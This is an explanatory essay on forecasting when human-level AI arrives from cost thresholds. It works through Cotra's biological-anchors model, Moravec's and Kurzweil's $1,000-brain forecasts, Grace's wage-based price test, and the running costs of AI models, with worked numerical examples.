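# Predicting the year of human-level AI from when someone can afford to build it

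## How a cost threshold gives a date

A cost-threshold forecast estimates when human-level AI will first exist by estimating when someone would pay what it costs to build. Human-level AI here means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human professional can do. Developers make such systems by training them, which means using computers to adjust a model's internal numbers over an enormous quantity of examples or attempts. Training costs more for larger models and harder tasks. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, what that would cost in each future year, and the most that any buyer would spend. The cost falls over time and the budget rises, and the forecast is the first year in which the budget covers the cost.

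The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This is a slightly lower bar than human-level AI. Cotra said in an interview (Filan, 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) that a model might be somewhat less capable than a person overall and still have such an effect. Karnofsky, in a summary of her report for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, reduces her question to "when will this be cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it?" He estimated that training a model larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time of writing. Nobody has that much money,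 so the question is about a future year.

### The threshold condition

The comparison uses four quantities. The computation requirement is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) needed to train human-level AI with the methods of a stated base year. Algorithmic progress lowers that number over time, as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Hardware price-performance is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys. Willingness to pay is the most that any one actor would spend in a given year on the final training run, the single computation that produces the finished model. It excludes spending on earlier experiments and failed runs.

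Human-level AI is affordable once

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ computation requirement

The product of the first two terms is the physical FLOP of the run. Multiplying this by the algorithmic gain, the factor by which methods have improved since the base year, gives effective compute. For example, if methods are four times as efficient as in a base year of 2020, a run of 10^26 physical FLOP has an effective compute of 4×10^26 FLOP. The affordability date is the first year in which the left side equals or exceeds the right.

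Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the same chain as two functions. One converts dollars into FLOP and the other converts FLOP into performance, and both improve every year. The resulting fall in price is easy to observe for a fixed task. They report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Nobody has yet observed a price for human-level AI, so forecasters have to argue for an estimate of how much compute it requires. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says in its guide to Cotra's report that affordability has clear trends to extrapolate, while the compute requirement does not.

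If each term on the left grows by a constant percentage a year, their product does too. Counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), an exponential becomes a straight line, and multiplication becomes addition. The date then follows from one division:

years to wait = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ combined growth in orders of magnitude a year

The gap is the base-10 logarithm of the requirement minus that of today's effective compute. The combined growth rate is the sum of the three separate rates. A quantity that doubles every D years grows by 0.301 ÷ D orders of magnitude a year, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.

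### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative but close to Cotra's. Suppose that in 2025 a buyer spends $1 billion on a final training run, a dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP, and methods are four times as efficient as in 2020. The run uses 4×10^26 physical FLOP, or 1.6×10^27 FLOP of effective compute. If training human-level AI requires 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, the run falls short by 34 − 27.2 = 6.8 orders of magnitude. A run that met the requirement would cost about $6 quadrillion in 2025.

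If spending doubles every 2 years, and chip prices and the compute requirement each halve every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by 0.151 + 0.120 + 0.120 = 0.391 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Growing by the required 6.8 orders of magnitude then takes 6.8 / 0.391 = 17.4 years, which puts the affordability date at about 2042. By then the run costs about $410 billion, a dollar buys about 120 times as many FLOP as in 2025, and training takes one five-hundredth of the FLOP needed with 2020 methods.

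If only the growth rate changes, the date becomes about 2032. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, gives a growth rate for effective compute of 10.7-fold a year (3.6-fold from more physical computation and 3.0-fold from better methods), based on Epoch AI's data and projections. At that rate, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, the same gap closes in 6.6 years.

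| Requirement in FLOP, 2020 methods | Date at 2.5-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 2035 | 2029 |
| 10^33 | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10^34 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^35 | 2045 | 2033 |
| 10^38 | 2053 | 2035 |

A tenfold error in the requirement, the starting budget or the starting chip price changes the gap by one order of magnitude, which shifts the date by 2.6 years at the slower growth rate and one year at the faster. The wait is the gap divided by the growth rate, so an error in the rate affects the whole wait, and halving the rate doubles it. Changing one component of the growth rate can move the date by years. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year instead of halving it every 2.5 years, and nothing else in the example changes, the date moves from 2042 to 2034.

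The requirement can still matter, because estimates of it disagree by far more than a factor of ten. Cotra's median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP within the one family of methods that scales up existing neural networks to the brain's computing power, and she told Filan that her full range spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The top and bottom rows of the table are 18 years apart at the slower rate and less than seven at the faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice among her estimates matters very little compared with the growth terms, which is truer with growth of 10.7-fold a year than with the growth Cotra assumed.

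The growth rate Cotra assumed is in some doubt. The same retrospective says that she, and Tom Davidson in a later model built on hers, expected 3.6-fold growth a year, which would put the example's date at 2037. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's model, gives about 2.5-fold for the original and about 12-fold for the newer data. Only the 2.5-fold figure agrees with the doubling times above. The 3.6 may be a slip, since it is also the retrospective's figure for the growth of physical computation alone.

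Published models rarely give a single date. They spread probability over many possible compute requirements, and the chance that human-level AI is affordable by a given year is the share of that probability lying below that year's effective compute. Cotra treated the requirement this way but entered her growth rates as single numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final distribution therefore leaves out uncertainty about those rates. This is a serious complaint because the date is calculated by dividing by the growth rate, so a forecaster who fixes that rate can be overconfident about the date even after allowing for wide uncertainty about the requirement.

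### Whose budget counts, and how far it can grow

The condition depends only on the largest budget. If 999 firms will pay at most $10 million for human-level AI and one will pay more, the 999 have no effect on when it first becomes affordable. It doesn't matter how much the typical company or government values the technology, as long as one actor values it highly and has the money.

Pilz and colleagues consider three buyers with different budgets. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches a given capability first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual. In the example, a buyer with a fixed $4 billion to spend, a hundredth of the leader's spending in 2042, would have to wait about eight years longer for better chips and methods to make up the hundredfold difference. The leader keeps advancing in the meantime, because the same improvements also increase what its money can do.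 Smaller buyers do catch up on tasks where performance above some level is no more useful, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s.

The relevant sum is the price of one training run, not a company's whole computing bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on a final training run in that quarter, and the run may have cost far less.

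Growth like that cannot continue indefinitely, so models include a limit on each trend. The size of the economy limits a buyer's spending, physics limits chips, and better methods presumably cannot reduce the required computation to zero. According to Epoch AI's description of Cotra's version, she caps spending on a run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, citing the Manhattan Project among her precedents, and assumes chip prices level off after six orders of magnitude of improvement. Her limit on algorithmic progress depends on which estimate of the required computation she uses.

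These caps can delay the predicted date. The United States economy was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3 percent a year, it reaches roughly $40 trillion in 2042, and 1 percent of that is $400 billion, about what the buyer in the example is paying by then. The cap would therefore delay any requirement above 10^34 FLOP. For 10^38 FLOP at the slower rate, the date moves from 2053 to about 2058, even if chips and methods keep improving at the same rate. In the faster case, physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, which makes the 2032 run about 4,700 times as large as the 2025 run. If chip prices still halve only every 2.5 years, the 2032 run costs about $750 billion, while 1 percent of GDP would be around $300 billion. The 2032 date therefore requires a buyer who will spend well over Cotra's cap, or chips that get cheaper faster than she assumed.

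Ceilings can also mean that there is no date. If the requirement exceeds the highest spending times the best price-performance times the largest algorithmic gain, the curves never meet. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* notes that in Cotra's model algorithmic progress stops after about 45 years and chip prices stop falling after about 50, after which only GDP growth raises effective compute. Her highest estimate of the requirement assumes that training takes as much computation as all of animal evolution performed. Under that assumption, the probability reaches 50 percent around 2090 and then stays there, largely because of where she set the limits.

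### Affordable, built, in wide use

Cotra told Filan that she uses the affordability date as a proxy for the date when someone has human-level AI. Developers might get there sooner, for instance if a collection of cheaper specialized models together have the same effect before anyone can train a single general one. They might get there later if they lack the data or the simulated environments in which a model can practice. Karnofsky adds that a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the work it is supposed to learn, and he allows that this last step could be prohibitively difficult.

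Wide use comes after training and has its own costs. Once a model exists, what customers pay depends on the cost of running it. As Pilz and colleagues note, a developer can sell access to a finished model, so others don't have to pay for their own training run. Use could therefore spread much faster than the ability to train. Building human-level AI may also take more than a single year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

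Forecasters do not always distinguish between these dates. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which combines the same four inputs, calculates the probability that the computing needs are met by a given year, but presents the result as a forecast of when transformative AI "will be deployed". *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who criticized Cotra's report, reads into it a tighter link between its compute estimates and overall timelines than the report claims.

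There are four views on how cost relates to the date of human-level AI. The oldest is that it will arrive when a machine that can do a person's work costs less than the person. Cotra dates it to the first year in which a single buyer can afford the training run, however expensive the resulting system may be. Davidson argues that AI below human level will increasingly speed up spending and research as the threshold nears. Yudkowsky denies that cost sets the date, because he expects it to depend on discoveries whose timing can't be predicted from trends in computation.

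## The view that it arrives when machines cost less than workers

On the oldest view of how cost sets the date, nobody will use a machine for a person's work until the machine is cheaper, because employers can already hire people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this argument most fully. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does, and predicted that this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

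### From the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina well, and programmers had written robot-vision software that does a similar job. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. That makes ten million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

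Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so the closeness of the contest fitted the estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain's true figure were ten times higher, the fraction would be one three-hundredth, which is almost as plausible.

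The estimate also assumes very efficient software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that programs would instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

He had some reason to expect that such programs would appear once the hardware did. In his own field, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built rules when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. If faster machines let programs learn what programmers would otherwise have to work out, cheap hardware also makes the software easier to produce.

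### Why the machine had to cost $1,000

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but didn't expect anyone to use them for AI. He asked why anyone would use "a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person, since real people were plentiful and cost much less. He thought the owners would keep such machines for physics simulations, which had no cheaper substitute. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he expected to happen when a "brain" cost about $1,000.

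The history of his field supported his view. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations late in the decade. Budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years. A forecaster who counted on one rich buyer would have been wrong throughout that time.

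Moravec had been that forecaster. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, describe how his forecasts changed:

| Written | Operations a second to match the brain | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A crash program costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer costing millions | In about twenty years |
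| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

The later dates mostly reflect his lower estimate of what buyers would spend. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, while the price he thought a buyer would pay fell more than a millionfold. If "a few billion" means $3 billion, he needed 300 million times as much computing power per dollar, with a factor of 100 coming from the higher brain estimate and a factor of 3 million from the smaller budget.

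The dates in the table are for hardware. In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec predicted that thousand-dollar computers would reach humanlike competence in forty years, at about 2038, after four decade-long generations of robots. He therefore allowed for some delay between a cheap enough computer and a machine that could think like a person, and 2038 is still in the future.

### Kurzweil and Legg

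Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, also dates the $1,000 brain, but without Moravec's argument about wages. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2×10^16 calculations a second, about 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, or around 2020 according to another passage in the essay. He thought the exact figure mattered little because the growth of computing was accelerating. Power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. For him, $1,000 is a convenient unit for plotting the trend. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and gave no reason why its owner would not use it for AI.

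Kurzweil's better-known date, 2029, is for software. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he called processing power necessary but not sufficient, and predicted that researchers would largely master the software of intelligence by 2029, mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page on his 2005 book. In its account, he argues that brain scanners double in resolution every year and that working models of the brain soon follow. AI Impacts objects that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with progress in hardware, so the argument doesn't show that the software would be ready on time.

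Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, took his forecast from Kurzweil. In 2011 he gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had first made the prediction more than twenty years earlier, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had not changed his mind. According to the 2009 blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, his reasoning also started from hardware, and he expected machines running at 10^18 FLOP a second to be commonplace by 2020. The post gives his 90 percent range for human-level AI as 2018 to 2036.

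Legg still sees a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, but by a fairly low standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his "minimal" version as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. AI that can do professional work at a human level falls somewhere between the two, so his forecast for it is probably a little later than 2028.

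According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a personal newsletter that cites Kurzweil's own later data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the 10^16 operations a second that Kurzweil had projected. That is about 10^14, Moravec's figure for the brain. If the two men's units are roughly comparable, Kurzweil's hardware was late, while $1,000 hardware matched Moravec's figure for the brain when he had predicted.

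Moravec was wrong, though, to expect that nobody would devote a $20 million computer to AI. Anthropic spends several times that on computing every day, at the rate Epoch AI reports for the third quarter of 2026.

### The price test

A threshold of $1,000 is hard to defend even on Moravec's own terms. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015) that a $1,000 machine doing useful work 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that. An employer who compares the machine with a worker should be willing to buy it long before its price falls to $1,000.

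Grace puts the threshold at about $1 million, roughly what a machine is worth if it lasts three years, works about 18 hours a day and replaces a person paid $50 an hour. If it worked only 40 hours a week, it would be worth about $310,000, still some 300 times Moravec's threshold of $1,000. She estimated that computing was getting ten times cheaper about every four years, so raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million makes the predicted date about twelve years earlier.

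Moravec might reply that the $1,000 covers only a robot's brain, and that the buyer also has to pay for a body, maintenance and programming. These extra costs could explain part of the gap, but they can't explain much of it in office work, where the machine needs no body.

Grace then estimated the hourly cost of hardware with the brain's computing power. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3×10^13 FLOP a second. In 2015 it cost about 10^-13 dollars to run one FLOP a second for an hour, so the hardware cost about $3 an hour, or about a thirtieth of a $100-an-hour wage. With prices falling tenfold every four years, the cost had dropped to $100 an hour about six years earlier, in 2009. The same method gives different dates for other estimates of the computing power needed, including three that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008 for simulating a brain in increasing physical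 detail.

| Brain estimate | FLOP a second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3×10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 book | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neuron firing | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

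A separate estimate from about 2009 also puts the first crossing near that year. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* priced the hardware for a brain-level machine built with graphics chips at $25,000 to $250,000. Its estimate of the brain's computing power ranged from a tenth of Moravec's to the same as his. Spread over three years of 40-hour weeks, the hardware price is $4 to $40 an hour.

Human-level AI did not arrive in 2009 or for many years afterwards, so Moravec's brain estimate and the claim that the price of hardware alone sets the date cannot both be right. If 100 million MIPS is enough, something other than hardware was missing, perhaps knowledge of how to write the software or a buyer willing to pay for the training run. The hourly price of running the AI does not include the cost of training it.

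A defender can keep the rule by raising the brain estimate. With 10^18 FLOP a second, the crossing comes in 2027 on Grace's price trend. If chip prices halve only every 2.5 years, as in the worked example based on Cotra's assumptions, it comes in about 2040. The test has not yet ruled out this version, but the defender needs a reason to choose the higher figure besides the failure of the lower one. By 2009, Moravec had postponed his own date for a different reason. Grace quotes him as saying that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that home computers would need another 20 or 30 years. She found no sign of the slowdown in her own price data.

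The argument about wages also holds as a claim about when employers will use the machines. An employer with ordinary work to do will not pay $1,000 an hour for a machine when a person will do the same work for $50. A Foresight Institute author describes an AI that costs a million dollars in 2020, a thousand in 2030 and a dollar in 2040. On that account, the machine exists for years before most employers have a reason to buy it.

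### What AI costs to run now

Grace had to guess how much hardware a machine worker would need. Developers now sell access to working models, usually at a price per token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A falling price per token may not make tasks cheaper if newer models use more tokens on each one.

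*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. It combines price and performance data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The cost of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning before answering.

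AI is quickly becoming cheaper than a person for work that last year's best model could do, but the cost of work that only the newest model can do is rising. Human-level AI will by definition be the newest model when it first appears, so the cost of current models on work they already do is a poor guide to what the first human-level system will cost to run.

Part of the fall in price may not continue, because competition can reduce a seller's profit margin only until the price reaches the seller's costs. To remove the effects of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at openly available models. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

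The cost of answering a benchmark question is also easier to predict than the cost of doing a job. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares the number of tokens models use in reasoning about code, chatting about code, and agentic coding, in which the model works through a software problem by itself over many steps. Agentic coding is far more expensive than the other two, and most of its cost comes from the text the model reads rather than writes. Costs vary widely across the 500 test problems and between repeated attempts at the same one. An employer knows a programmer's hourly rate in advance but may not know what an agent's work will cost until the agent has finished.

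The cost of using an agent also includes its failed attempts. Suppose an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, and a person paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each result. Each attempt then costs $20 and each success costs $80, of which $20 is for computing. If a person could do the whole task in an hour at the same wage, the agent would cost more, even though its computing bill is a third of that wage. These numbers are invented, but any fair comparison between an agent and a worker needs real values for all of them, and a price per token gives only part of the cost per attempt.

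### Why the first system may be expensive to run

Deep Blue, an example from Moravec's own article, is a good counterexample to his rule. IBM paid for it even though no chess club would have hired it in place of a grandmaster, because top chess computers brought their sponsors what Moravec called millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. He also noted that oil exploration and intelligence gathering kept access to the largest computers through the lean decades because the returns were high enough. A buyer with an unusual reason to pay can therefore get a capability first, at a price that makes no sense for anyone else.

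Buyers would have stronger reasons to pay more than a worker costs for human-level AI than they had for chess computers. A company could run a few copies on its most valuable research problems, or run one briefly to show investors that it works. A thousand hours at $10,000 an hour costs $10 million, far less than Anthropic was spending on computing each week in the third quarter of 2026.

The system might not stay expensive for long. At $10,000 an hour, it would have to get 200 times cheaper to match a $50 wage. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, that would take 2.3 to 3.3 years. A system that cost $1 million an hour would take about four to six years to reach the same wage. If only hardware got cheaper, at Grace's rate of tenfold every four years, the 200-fold drop would take about nine years. The faster estimates assume that the trend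 on benchmarks also holds for whole jobs, which nobody has shown.

A system can also be expensive to train but cheap to run. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the result into each robot. In that case, the date depends on when someone can afford the training run, because the finished system costs less than a worker from the start.

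Wages could still affect the date through the training budget. A developer that spends $10 billion on training and makes $10 on each hour of work it sells must sell a billion hours to recover the money, about what 500,000 full-time employees work in a year. It can't sell that much ordinary work at a price above the wage. If investors would fund training only because they expected such sales, and they thought running costs would stay high, they would hold back and human-level AI would come later. This is the best remaining version of Moravec's argument, but it is weaker if investors expect running costs to fall as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, because they can then fund training before the product is competitive.

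Some forecasters define human-level AI partly by how its cost compares with a worker's wage. A report on AGI timing published by Open Philanthropy defines AGI as a program that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, within a limit on cost. Under a definition like that, a system that matches professionals but costs $10,000 an hour doesn't count until it gets cheaper, so the predicted date can be several years later than one based on ability alone.

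Researchers could look at individual kinds of professional work to settle whether the wage threshold affects when human-level AI is first built. For each kind, they would record when an AI system first did the work reliably, what each success then cost, including failures and checking, and what a professional charged. If the first successes usually cost more than the professional, developers are building systems before they can undercut the wage, and the threshold affects only how fast use spreads. If developers repeatedly had the means to build a system but waited until it could undercut the professional, Moravec was right about buyers. Funding decisions would also be evidence, especially if investors turned down a large training run because the resulting model would cost too much to run.

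## The view that it arrives when one buyer can afford the training run

Ajeya Cotra thinks that forecasts based on the price of a brain-sized computer left out the larger cost, which is finding the program to run on it. She told Filan that Kurzweil and others had priced only a machine that could run a program like the human brain. In her central case, finding the program takes as much computation as running the finished model at human speed for about 95 billion years.

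She therefore asks in which year one AI project could obtain enough computation to train a transformative model. She calls a model transformative if many copies of it at work would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling in two and a half years instead of 25. She has in mind a model that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thinks such a model would meet the test but may be more than is needed, since a model with some gaps in its abilities could make up for them by being superhuman at other work.

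On her numbers, wages have little effect on the date, because running the model is cheap for anyone who can pay to train it. She expects the model to need about 10^16 FLOP for each second of work at human speed. At the 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar she assumed for 2025, an hour of work would cost about $90. By 2042 it would cost about 80 cents, while a training run would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

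### Why she treats computation as the bottleneck

Epoch AI's guide to the report gives several reasons for focusing on computation. Developers already make their best systems by training large models, so it is natural to ask when that method could produce a transformative one. The method also relies on brute force, so the date it gives is a soft upper bound, since transformative AI would arrive sooner if someone found a cheaper method.

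A lack of computing power also seems to have held the field back before. Researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern neural networks decades ago, but the methods became competitive only once faster computers were available. Later studies found that performance improves in a regular way as training runs get larger. Epoch AI reports that the computation used in training grew ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, while methods had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012.

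The comparison of growth rates is the weakest of these reasons. It shows that developers bought much more computation, but they might have done so because it was easier to get than new ideas. Old methods that began to work on new machines are better evidence, at least for the methods researchers already had.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra starts her estimate of the computation requirement with the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate allows 1 to 10 FLOP per firing, which gives roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. That is about 30 times Moravec's figure as Grace converted it. The estimate leaves out most of what happens inside neurons. Cotra pointed out to Filan that there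 are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as one synapse to make up most of the total.

She then adjusts for the quality of methods in 2020. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. Eyes have better resolution than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they cost far more to manufacture. Cotra thinks this disadvantage might add a couple of orders of magnitude, and settles on a model ten times as large as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes what a person would process in one second. For a language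 model, that is the time it takes to read three or four words.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they turn an input into an output. She expected a transformative model to do this between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second, a range that covers how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. These ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her median is 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

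Larger models also need more data. From studies of existing networks, she estimated that the number of training examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the examples. At her median size that comes to about 22 trillion. The calculation is then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

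The first and last terms multiply to about 2×10^29 FLOP. This requirement grows almost as the square of the brain estimate, because a larger model uses more compute per example and also needs more examples. If the true figure for the brain is ten times hers, the requirement is about 63 times as high, which delays the date by 4.6 years at the 2.5-fold annual growth in the worked example.

### How long the model waits for feedback

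The remaining term is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be scored almost immediately, but for a model trained to run a company, the results might take years to appear. Each training example would then require years of running the model, so a horizon a thousand times as long makes the total computation required for training a thousand times as large. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

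She expected short horizons to be enough for a fair amount of ordinary work. A customer-service call lasts a few minutes, and a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, so the effective horizon is probably shorter than the call. She guessed that models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of human labor.

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on how people learn. She argued that a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to have a transformative effect by itself. Standard training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a professional player trains for a few years. Researchers had used the same basic training method for decades without making it dramatically better at learning from few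 examples. She therefore expected them to use it to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar over animal generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two animals learns better, comparing two models may take as long.

Cotra used video games to check whether this was consistent with what AI could do in 2020. People take an hour or more to get good at an unfamiliar game. She estimated that training a model with somewhat less computing power than a mouse brain to learn new games that quickly would cost about $200 million. Nobody had an obvious reason to spend that much on it, so she could infer little from the absence of such a model about whether meta-learning would work.

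Developers might also find ways to shorten the horizon. A person who recognizes a promising first step can reward it right away, as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them to make a decision that would otherwise take months to assess. Some long-term behavior may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples.

Real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra gives an example with ten timescales, rising by factors of ten from one second to 32 years. If a model can do 80 percent of its training at the shortest timescale, 80 percent of what remains at the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20 percent each time, the average is 4.4 years. Those averages differ by a factor of about 150,000, a gap that takes 13 years to close at the growth rate in the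 worked example. Nobody had measured this share for a transformative task, and Cotra reports that much of the disagreement among the people she talked to seemed to come from different intuitions about it.

### The six anchors

Cotra divides horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand, with a typical value in the middle. The short band runs from one second to 17 minutes (typically 32 seconds), the medium band from 17 minutes to 12 days (typically 8.8 hours), and the long band from 12 days to 32 years (typically about a year). These bands give three of her six biological anchors. The anchors are quantities taken from the brain, a lifetime or evolution, and she uses them to estimate how much computation is required. Each anchor has a probability distribution and a weight, which is her probability that the anchor best describes the least computation that would have been enough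 with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, raised to allow for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network ten times brain size, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
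| Medium horizon | A network ten times brain size, feedback within 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network ten times brain size, feedback within 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None is enough | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

Some summaries differ from these figures. Epoch AI's guide gives the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20, the reverse of Cotra's text, and puts their medians at 10^32 and 10^37. It is safest to treat all the medians as accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

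The lifetime anchor begins with 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, partly because models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job involving language.

She then lowers the probability of compute requirements that companies could already have met. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for a transformative model, she reasons, some company would have built one. She rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and applies a gradually weaker penalty up to 10^27. This removes about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one, and raises the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28. The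 argument is convincing for sums that companies were already spending, but weaker for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because a company would pay for that only if it already believed the run might work.

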